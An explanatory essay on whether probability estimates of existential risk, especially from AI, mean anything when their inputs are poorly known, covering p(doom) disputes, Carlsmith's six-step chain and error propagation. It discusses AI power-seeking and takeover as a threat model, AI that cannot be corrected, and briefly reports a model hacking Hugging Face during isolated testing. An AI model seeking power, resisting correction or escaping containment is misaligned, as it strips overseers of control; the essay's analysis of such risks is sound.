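# Whether quantitative estimates of existential risk are useful when their inputs are poorly known

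## What an existential-risk estimate is and why its inputs are disputed

An existential-risk estimate is a probability that someone assigns to human extinction, or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, usually within a stated period and from a stated cause such as nuclear war, a pandemic or artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers, risk analysts, forecasters and AI researchers all produce such estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 of them across 13 kinds of hazard. Nobody has observed the event itself, so estimators have to derive its probability from other inputs, and disputes over the estimates are mostly about those inputs.

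### The dispute of September 2026

The dispute reached the general news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems follow human goals and values, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and that his concern is later systems that improve themselves.

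The software engineer Jake Gold replied within days in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He accepted that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but objected that this number was not based on any data, model or observation, while most readers would take it for an expert's measurement. Later that month Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same complaint about a figure of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, calling it "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

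Hinton partly agrees. He had told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a "wild guess". The economist Tim Harford, who is sceptical of the whole exercise in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" while conceding that nobody knows how to arrive at a sensible estimate. So the two camps disagree less about where the number comes from than about whether a guess of this kind is worth stating.

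Part of the trouble is that the same percentage can refer to different events. Hubinger specified the death of all humans, but it is uncertain which event Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to. Scribner gives it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, while Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A collapse that leaves a billion survivors is a different event from extinction, and it ought to be at least as probable as any collapse that leaves none.

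An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The main forecasting studies define a *global catastrophe* as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive, which today would be over 800 million people. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe and not an existential one.

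*P(doom)* is popular shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often given without a date or a definition. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean extinction by it, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The article lists figures from Elon Musk (around 20%), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10% to 25%, for a "catastrophic outcome") and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%). These figures differ partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they are answering different questions, and readers can't tell from the list alone how much each contributes.

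The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A 10% chance is roughly 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years, but roughly 0.1% a year if spread over a century. Hubinger gave a decade, Hinton said "the coming decades" in Constantin's paraphrase, and many p(doom) figures come with no period.

An estimate also depends on the conditions it assumes. In the opening summary, Maxwell writes that the 10% holds "without proper safeguards", words that Hubinger did not use. If safeguards had an even chance of being in place and would remove the danger completely, a 10% risk without them would be a 5% risk overall. Beard and colleagues handle this problem by assuming business as usual, meaning that people keep working against each risk about as hard as they did when the assessor wrote. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and new rules.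 They also point out that a frightening estimate may prompt people to work harder against the risk, which would make the estimate wrong.

Maxwell's headline also gives a flat 10% where Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%. Rowe and Beard (2018) had already written in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that journalists and policymakers who receive a range or a threshold tend to treat its middle or one of its ends as the prediction.

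### Kinds of probability and kinds of uncertainty

Hubinger's "I personally think" marks the estimate as a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Rowe and Beard contrast this subjective, or Bayesian, notion with the frequentist one, which defines probability as how often something has happened in a run of observed cases. On a strict frequentist view, nobody can assign a probability to extinction by AI, because no such run of cases exists, so nearly everyone in the field works with credences.

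That does not justify just any number. Beard and colleagues describe the Bayesian rule as requiring people who hold a credence to give their reasons for it, so that others can challenge or update it. Hubinger gave one reason, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems and is not clearly on track to find one. This is relevant, but Hubinger did not explain in the post why it supports 10% rather than 2% or 50%.

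A *point estimate* is a single number for an unknown quantity, without a range. Rowe and Beard's example is a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an extinction-level asteroid impact. They compare it with an interval from Barrett and colleagues, who were 90% confident that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%. The interval is more informative about what its makers know, even though it looks like the weaker statement.

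*Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance in the world. A fair die shows a six one time in six, and no amount of study improves the guess about the next roll. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the die is loaded and nobody has said which way, a sensible bettor still says one in six before the first roll, but a thousand rolls would change the answer. Critics find a bare 10% estimate of AI catastrophe so unsatisfying because the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, and the number alone doesn't show how far the next piece of evidence might move it.

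When an estimate comes from a model, the model's inputs, or *parameters*, are the numbers it needs but does not produce. *Parameter uncertainty* is not knowing their right values. Beard and colleagues give an example from virology, where some researchers make influenza strains more dangerous in order to study them. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that such work starts a pandemic, using a simple model that combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Fouchier used the same model for the same risk, but the two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million.

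*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the model has the right steps and relations. An analyst who projects past laboratory accidents forward assumes that the rate stays constant. Fouchier objects that safety standards have generally risen. David Manheim raises the opposite concern about natural and other biological risks, since global travel and dense megacities may make the past a poor guide to how far an outbreak spreads. Counting old accidents more accurately would not resolve either objection.

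### Three routes to a number

The oldest way to estimate a risk is to count past events. The analyst chooses a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how often a new event will occur, and divides the number of events by the number of years the record covers. Researchers have done this for asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and solar storms. When the record contains only small events, they assume a regular relation between size and frequency and extend it to sizes nobody has seen, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did for deaths from biological weapons. Counting can make the past look safer than it was, because a catastrophe that wipes out all observers can never appear in the observers' own records. This bias is hard to correct.

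Another way to estimate a risk is to model its causes. Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four events in sequence. Engineers use a more elaborate version called a fault tree. They start from the failure, work backwards through everything that could cause it, assign a probability to each branch and combine them. Analysts have drawn such trees for AI safety too. The tree shows what would have to happen and where someone might intervene, but analysts still need a source for the probabilities on its branches.

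The remaining method is direct judgment. In Beard and colleagues' review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or of others. Panels and tournaments have since asked many people instead of one, but they still collect judgments. Beard and colleagues rate individual opinion very low for how it handles uncertainty. Few of the people who offered such numbers had trained themselves to do so, or stated how unsure they were.

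Estimates of existential risk also depend heavily on a person's initial beliefs. In most sciences, a poor initial belief matters less as data accumulate, but there is very little data on existential risk. Some writers base their initial estimate on the doomsday argument, which estimates how much human history remains by assuming that people now alive hold no special place in it. Its users have reached results ranging from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it does so within a century.

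Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two routes. The record of past impacts gives a frequency, and astronomers also track asteroids and model their orbits. Near misses add evidence where the impact record is short. Beard and colleagues present Gordon Woo's reasoning for this. Suppose asteroids of some size strike with a probability of 0.004 a year and records go back a hundred years. The chance of no strike in that time is about 67%, so an analyst who counted only strikes would probably see none and underestimate the danger. Counting objects of the same size that passed close by would correct the error.

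Even the estimate for impacts depends partly on judgment. Rowe and Beard derive their 1 in 10 million from Chapman's work, and the later review lists Chapman among the writers who present a great deal of evidence on impacts and then reach a conclusion without an explicit method for getting from one to the other. Whether any humans would survive a given impact is also partly a guess, though one based on measurements, because no human extinction has ever occurred to compare it with.

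Gold compares AI risk estimates with the work of epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic, who had earlier outbreaks, populations to study and tested biological mechanisms. AI risk estimates have no equivalent evidence behind them. According to Beard and colleagues, Yampolskiy once extrapolated from past failures of AI systems, but that work produced no probability, so it is not the source of his 99.99% estimate.

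### What the numbers are for

How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses, each of which requires much less accuracy than the one before.

The most demanding use of an estimate is in weighing costs and benefits. An insurer, or a government choosing how much to spend, multiplies the probability by the loss, so a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the answer. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any position on the risk, yet he reasons in this way that if mathematicians could cut it by 0.1%, the work would be worth doing, because the expected saving is over eight million lives. His calculation doesn't depend on whether the total risk is 1% or 30%, but it does depend on the 0.1%, which is at least as hard to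 know as the total.

A policymaker can rank two dangers by likelihood without knowing the precise probability of either. Barrett's interval for accidental nuclear war spans a factor of 7,000, which is far too wide for pricing insurance, but its lower end is still a hundred times the yearly figure for an extinction-level asteroid. Accidental nuclear war is therefore clearly the more likely of the two, though this ranking doesn't account for severity. Rowe and Beard complain that people see such a wide range and conclude that the risk is too poorly understood to act on, when an upper end of 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention.

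Coordination between groups requires the least from an estimate, because the parties only need to agree, for example on an upper or lower bound. A number can serve as a placeholder while people get on with other work, or it can raise awareness among audiences who demand a figure whether or not one is appropriate. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is stated as a lower bound, but it is doubtful that the parties would agree on it, given that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

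Rowe and Beard warn that people easily take a number meant for one use and apply it to another. For example, a figure offered to draw attention can end up in a cost-benefit calculation that it was never good enough for.

### The sceptical argument

With these distinctions in hand, the case against the estimates can take a definite form:

1. The output of an estimate is no better than its inputs.
2. The inputs for AI catastrophe are poorly known.
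3. No method repairs them.
4. So the estimates carry no useful information.

Premise 1 is nearly a truism about precision, but how much harm a bad input does depends on how the model uses it. Premise 2 has wide support, including from Hinton. Gold goes further and writes that the number "has no evidence behind it", which seems too strong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while being tested in an isolated environment, and that is evidence about how well companies can contain their systems. But there is no agreed way to turn such evidence into a probability of extinction.

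Premise 3 is less settled. Beard and colleagues think structured ways of questioning experts would improve on the informal surveys common in work on AI, but they admit that nobody can test an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any available method makes risk estimates fit for use in public policy.

Even if we grant all three premises, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "useful" means. If it means accurate, the conclusion follows, or nearly does. If it means good for ranking risks, the answer depends heavily on which risks are compared. The asteroid estimate is about 1 in a million per decade, so AI would still rank above asteroids as a cause of extinction even if Hubinger's estimate were 10,000 times too high. There is no such margin for error when comparing AI with engineered pandemics, whose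 probability is also largely a matter of judgment.

An estimate may also help locate disagreement. Yampolskiy and LeCun differ, but their overall views don't make clear whether they disagree about how capable AI will become, whether people can control it, or what it would do if they could not. If both put a number on each of those steps, readers could see where they disagree, even if every number were poor.

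Finally, an estimate may be useful for making decisions. Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that a person who hears that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing does not get on. Constantin reports the remark as an answer to Huang. It is a fair answer to the charge of false precision, because the passenger does not need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. But it assumes that staying off the bus has few drawbacks. Huang would deny that, since he has also complained that talk of doom could scare young people away from college and called such predictions "hurtful".

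## How errors in the inputs pass through a multi-step estimate

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that an estimate is no better than its inputs. Estimates that multiply a chain of probabilities are a good test of this premise, because anyone can follow an error from the step where it enters to the final figure. The estimator lists the events that would have to happen on the way to a catastrophe, estimates how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have happened (its *conditional probability*), and multiplies the results. For example, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards is 4/52 times 3/51, since one ace has already gone. The same rule holds exactly for any sequence of events, so if a chain gives a bad result, the fault lies in the numbers or in the choice of steps.

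### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain for AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The chain has six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, strategy, hacking), make plans, and understand what power over people would gain them: 65%.
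2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

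The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new values for the separate steps, so readers can't tell from it which values changed.

If Carlsmith had written 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% for the first five steps and left the sixth unchanged, the product would have been 10.4%. Few readers would argue about whether a step should be 46% or 40%, but five differences of that size, all in the same direction, double the answer.

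A single large error does the same. In a product, a proportional error in one input reaches the output at full size, so putting the third step at 80% would also have doubled the total. The sixth step has much less room to do harm in that direction, since replacing 95% with certainty only brings the total to 5.4%. (Working out how much of the total uncertainty each step accounts for is a job for sensitivity analysis.)

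When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%. The central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and on which considerations came to mind. Drawing the values at random from ranges narrowed the spread a little, but Carlsmith warned that this method misses some correlations between the steps.

### Three uncertain steps

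Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and an analyst's best guess for the probability of each is 0.3. The analyst is 90% sure that each value is within a factor of two of that guess, between 0.15 and 0.6. Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

To put a range around that figure, the analyst has to assume something about the shape of the errors. A convenient choice is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve, so that a guess is as likely to be twice too high as twice too low. (It lets a probability exceed 1 about once in 500 draws, which is impossible, but capping those draws hardly changes the results.)

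Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number. Each step here is uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling, either way. Three independent steps together are therefore uncertain by √3, or about 1.7, doublings, which is a factor of 3.3. Dividing and multiplying 2.7% by 3.3 gives a 90% range of about 0.8% to 9%.

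The errors partly cancel because they are rarely all in the same direction. If the true values of the first two inputs are 0.6 and 0.15, their product is still 0.09, as the analyst estimated. If each of the three values independently has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.6, all three will exceed it only once in 8,000 times (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose the errors have a common source. Perhaps the analyst is too pessimistic about how competently people handle new technology, and this has biased every step. If one value is too high, the others are too high by the same factor, so the errors don't cancel. Three doublings make a factor of eight, and the range widens to 0.3% to 22%. There is now a 1 in 20 chance that all three values exceed 0.6.

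| | Errors independent | Errors move together |
|---|---|---|
| Product of best guesses (the median) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 90% range | 0.8% to 9% | 0.3% to 22% |
| Mean | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Weight on values below 3% | 56% | 53% |

The gap between the columns grows with the number of steps. If each of six steps is uncertain by a factor of two, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 when the errors are independent and 64 when they are shared.

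Real multi-step estimates fall somewhere between the two columns, and those for AI risk are probably closer to the right-hand one. Someone who thinks power-seeking systems will be hard to avoid (Carlsmith's third step) will tend to think they will also be hard to stop (the fifth), because both judgments depend on the same beliefs about how capable the systems are and how well institutions respond.

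### Mean, median and the hope of a low-risk world

The median, the value with half the weight on each side, is 2.7% in both columns. The mean is higher because the errors are lopsided when measured in percentage points. In the right-hand column, a product one-eighth of the best guess is 2.4 percentage points below it, while a product eight times the best guess is 19 points above it.

The mean is the number to use for a bet or a decision. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge is equally likely to be sound, with a 0.1% chance of collapsing this year, or rotten, with a 20% chance. The engineer's probability of collapse should be the ordinary average, just over 10%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two figures, is only 1.4%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would lose money across many such bridges. The geometric mean of a log-normal distribution equals its median,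 so an analyst who multiplies median guesses and presents the result as *the* probability makes the same mistake.

The median and mean could differ greatly for AI risk. Treating Carlsmith's span of 1% to 40% as the 90% range of a log-normal distribution, which Carlsmith does not propose, would give a median of about 6% and a mean of about 12%.

Multiplying uncertain numbers puts most of the weight at the low end, so the risk is probably low. Even in the right-hand column, more than half the weight lies below 3%, and nearly three quarters lies below the mean of 6%. But the mean already counts those low values, so an alarming estimate need not come from ignoring the spread. An analyst who says "the risk is probably under 3%" and one who says "the risk is 6%" may hold exactly the same beliefs, but a listener needs the second figure to decide what odds to accept.

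The spread does matter if somebody can find out where in it the true figure lies, since a government that learned the probability of AI catastrophe was 0.5% would act differently from one that learned it was 20%. But it is doubtful that such a true probability exists in the way that a coin can have a real bias nobody has measured yet. The spread may only describe how far the analyst's credence would move with more evidence.

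A multi-step estimate can become more reassuring, with less justification, when its inputs come from different people. An analyst can ask many people about every step, multiply together answers drawn at random from different respondents, and treat the products as the range of informed opinion. Suppose there are only two advisers and three steps, and the optimist gives 0.1 at each step while the pessimist gives 0.9. Their own totals are 0.1% and 73%, so someone who trusts them equally should estimate 36.5%. Random mixing yields eight equally likely combinations, six of which include answers from both advisers, and the average falls to 12.5%. If the analyst then uses the geometric mean instead, the estimate falls to 2.7%, without any new information about AI.

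Random mixing would be fair if the two advisers disagreed about each step for unrelated reasons, but they don't. If the first step happens, that should lower anyone's trust in the optimist about the second and third, and random mixing doesn't account for this.

Geometric averages are easier to justify when several forecasters have looked at the same evidence and interpret it differently. An ordinary average barely changes if one of them says 0.01% instead of 1%, although these are very different opinions. This supports using geometric averages to combine other people's forecasts, but it doesn't justify an analyst giving less weight to the higher-risk half of their own uncertainty.

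### Paths left out

A chain gives the probability of one route to the outcome, and there may be others. Carlsmith therefore describes the six-step product as a lower bound, even on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or systems that don't fully meet the first step's description might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

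The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner put a second route into the formula itself. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the probability of doom as

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

Here p1 is the chance that transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the period. The second input, p2, is the chance that this AI, if it arrives, takes over the important decisions. Given a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p3. The last input, p4, is the chance that an AI with good initial goals cannot be corrected when those goals later go wrong, for instance because its projects have slow side effects that nobody foresaw. The factor (1 − p3) keeps the formula from counting the same catastrophe twice.

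With all four inputs at 0.5, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of just under 19%. An analyst who considered only the first route would get an estimate a third too low. The error is larger in one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, where p1 is 1, p2 is 0.8, and p3 and p4 are 0.1 each. The routes then contribute 8% and 7.2%, so leaving out the second route nearly halves the estimate.

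Errors affect the total differently when the formula includes a sum. With every input again set to 0.5, halving p1 or p2 halves the total, because both routes depend on them. Halving p3 lowers the total only from about 19% to 16%. An AI that is more likely to start with good goals is also more likely to reach the point where those goals can go wrong later, so part of the probability removed from the first route is added to the second.

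Growiec and Prettner chose all the numbers in these illustrations to reproduce totals that well-known people have stated. They know of no expert estimates of the four inputs. Very different inputs can also give nearly the same total, so a p(doom) alone is not enough to infer the beliefs behind it. Someone confident that AI is coming and fairly hopeful about controlling it might put arrival at 100%, takeover at 30%, p3 at 0.3 and p4 at 0.5, which gives 20%. Someone with no idea might put all four at 0.5 and get about the same total.

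### Later steps set too low

A well-known failure of a chain estimate comes from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. In a passage that appears in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that he assumed a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies out to 1.6%, or roughly 2%.

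Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, traces the error mainly to the later stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%. A candidate who has survived four hard stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should assume this in advance when estimating the remaining stages. People find this difficult and tend to picture the same weak candidate getting that far by luck. Silver's estimate also left out the possibility that Trump would win enough delegates to make the sixth stage unnecessary, which he did.

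Replacing Silver's last two stages with the markets' 75% raises the estimate from 1.6% to 4.7%. Raising each of the first four from 50% to 63% then brings it to about 12%. Silver gave Trump roughly that chance by January 2016, according to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016). It also falls within the 10% to 15% range that Silver later called "entirely appropriate", in a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread.

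One upset doesn't prove much, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. People also remember this forecast because Trump won. If he had faded like Herman Cain or Michele Bachmann, the earlier candidates Silver's team compared him with, nobody would be using the case to teach probability. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver made similar points about single events and hindsight but still judged the early forecasts overconfident. The inputs were also weaker than they looked. Morris explains that they were "subjective odds", not the output of a statistical model, because the modern nomination process goes back only to 1972 and offered too few cases to build one.

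The three-step example shows how to condition each probability on the earlier steps. When the errors move together, the analyst's average for the first step is 0.33. If that step happens, the shared value is probably high, so the average for the second step should rise to 0.39. If the second step happens too, the average for the third should rise to 0.47. The product of the three is 6%, the mean in the right-hand column of the table. An analyst who uses 0.33 for all three steps gets 3.5%, the mean in the left-hand column. Ignoring the correlation between errors is therefore the same mistake as failing to condition on earlier steps, and an analyst who conditions fully needs no further correction for correlation.

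Arbital adds that people are reluctant to give probabilities near 0 or 1. A forecaster who never gives a stage more than 80% can bring even a practically certain event down to about 1% by splitting it into twenty stages and multiplying their probabilities. Someone who wants a low estimate therefore has a reason to keep adding stages.

A more recent estimate shows how hard it is to tell whether a chain has these faults. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten conditional probabilities to estimate whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, by 2043. Their steps include inventing the algorithms (60%), teaching the systems faster than humans learn (40%), running them for under $25 an hour (16%) and avoiding disruption by war (70%). The product of all ten is 0.4%. They concede that a framework with ten factors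 is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name both faults but say they have avoided them.

Their defence on conditioning is better than Silver's would have been. They expect that, in a world on course for such AI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which raises one of their numbers. They also expect that governments would regulate more and rivals would be more prepared for war, which lowers others. The steps can be positively or negatively correlated, so a critic can't assume that every multi-step estimate is too low.

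The doubt is about the technical steps. If researchers solved the first two problems well before 2043, that would suggest intelligence is easier to engineer than expected and make a 16% chance of low running costs look pessimistic. Doubling that probability would still leave the total below 1%. To reach 10%, the typical step would have to rise from about 58% to about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider numbers like that unreasonably high, but a reader who already expects rapid progress would readily assign them. Nobody can check the estimate against the outcome yet, because the deadline is still sixteen years away.

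The robot requirement is a clearer problem. One of the ten steps, given a 60% probability, requires cheap and capable robots. That is reasonable if the question is about nearly all valuable work, but an AI could be dangerous without robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders observe that a system that had to do one exceptional thing once, such as designing a weapon that could wipe out life, would not need to be cheap or versatile. Anyone who used their 0.4% as the first step of an existential-risk estimate would therefore leave out some of the most important routes to catastrophe.

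Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who considers catastrophe very likely, calls multiplying the probabilities of successive stages "a doomed methodology" in a passage quoted on Arbital, and says people should give it up. This seems too strong. If a stage's probability doesn't properly account for the earlier stages, the remedy is to re-estimate it on the assumption that they have occurred. Carlsmith replies that forecasting the conclusion directly has its own bias, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do require many.

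### When splitting a question helps

The evidence from these cases that people judge better when they split a question into parts is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Carlsmith recast the six-step argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, close to the original answer. Carlsmith also restated it as a case for things going well and made the numbers match, which an author who wants two versions of an argument to agree can usually do. Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful but a weak guard against bias, because by then the six steps had become a habit of thought.

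Splitting an estimate into steps does not guarantee that experts will agree. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same model of laboratory accidents as Fouchier but reached a very different answer.

Splitting an estimate into steps seems most likely to improve accuracy when there is separate evidence for one of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a step for severe economic depressions. They suppose that one occurs about every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance over twenty years, and that half of such depressions would delay AI past 2043, for a 5% chance of derailment. A reader can check the frequency against history and argue about the share that would cause a delay. By contrast, their explanation of the 60% for inventing the algorithms begins "Hard to say". Separating out depressions made a small part of the estimate better supported but did not improve the rest.

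Most of Carlsmith's steps resemble the algorithms, not the depression. Carlsmith drew on earlier investigations of AI progress for the first step, but the others rest mainly on argument about systems that did not exist in 2021. Carlsmith claims little accuracy for the numbers and says they are meant to be more specific than "significant risk" and to let people disagree productively.

### How far the first premise holds

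The premise holds for a product and, if anything, understates the uncertainty. When each input was uncertain by a factor of two, the output was uncertain by a factor of 3.3 at best and eight at worst. The product of the best guesses was also too low as a probability, by a factor of more than two when the errors moved together, even though no single guess was biased high or low. These results assume that the list of steps is correct. A wrong list would add an error that no range around the inputs can show.

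The uncertainty is much smaller when measured in percentage points. Each input could lie anywhere within a 45-point range, but if the errors are independent, the product stays within a range of about 8 points. Even if the errors are fully shared, there is a 95% chance that the product is below 22%. An analyst with inputs this vague can therefore still reject a probability of 50% for that route with some confidence. Because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, one step with a low, well-supported probability caps the whole route, however little anyone knows about the other steps. The cap doesn't apply to routes that avoid that step.

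An estimate that averages its inputs instead of multiplying them can be more precise than any of them. If three people independently guess the same quantity, and each guess is uncertain by a factor of two, their geometric average is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.5. This depends on the guesses being independent, which is hard to assume in this field. Carlsmith notes discussing AI risk most often with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it.

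## When the model itself is wrong: reactors, the Space Shuttle and climate economics

A calculation can start from accurate inputs and still give the wrong answer if the analyst left out a way for things to fail, relied on a theory that doesn't apply, or made an arithmetic mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed a simple formula to account for such errors.

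### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the report's argument is sound. The writers of the report can't include the possibility that their own argument fails, so their figure is P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. A reader wants P(X), which covers both cases:

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

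In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term stays at about one in a billion, but the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and making the original calculation more precise would barely change it.

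One in a thousand is a modest guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where an argument can fail. Lord Kelvin's *theory* failed when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their *model* left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a *calculation* error: a contractor's software used imperial units, and NASA's expected metric ones.

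### What to assume if the argument fails

The thousandfold increase in the example depends on the second one-in-a-thousand figure, P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what its value should be. If P(X|not A) is one in ten, the total probability rises to one in 10,000. If it is one in a million, the total is only two in a billion, and the reader could have used the report's figure with little harm.

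A reader who finds a flaw in a safety argument should go back to whatever they would have believed without it, because the flaw is not itself evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel. P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, therefore has to be estimated from evidence outside the argument, such as a known mechanism or a record of similar cases.

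Their main test case is the particle collider. Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, many at far higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis used this argument to put the risk at no more than two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated upper bound.

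RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument, which ignored survivorship bias. But their corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Ord and colleagues present this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety case, and it does support a substantial P(not A). It also suggests that P(X|not A) can be tiny, because experts missed the flaw for years and correcting it revealed no danger.

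For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. A catastrophe would mean the loss of at least 6.5 billion lives. If society would tolerate no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of catastrophe has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed case, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

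But the physicists had given more than one argument. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown whether they are dangerous. Even if both arguments failed, a black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. Three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of failing, would have a one in a million chance of all failing. These three share some physics, so the real chance of all three failing is higher, but Ord and colleagues agree that backup arguments are the right way to reduce this kind of risk.

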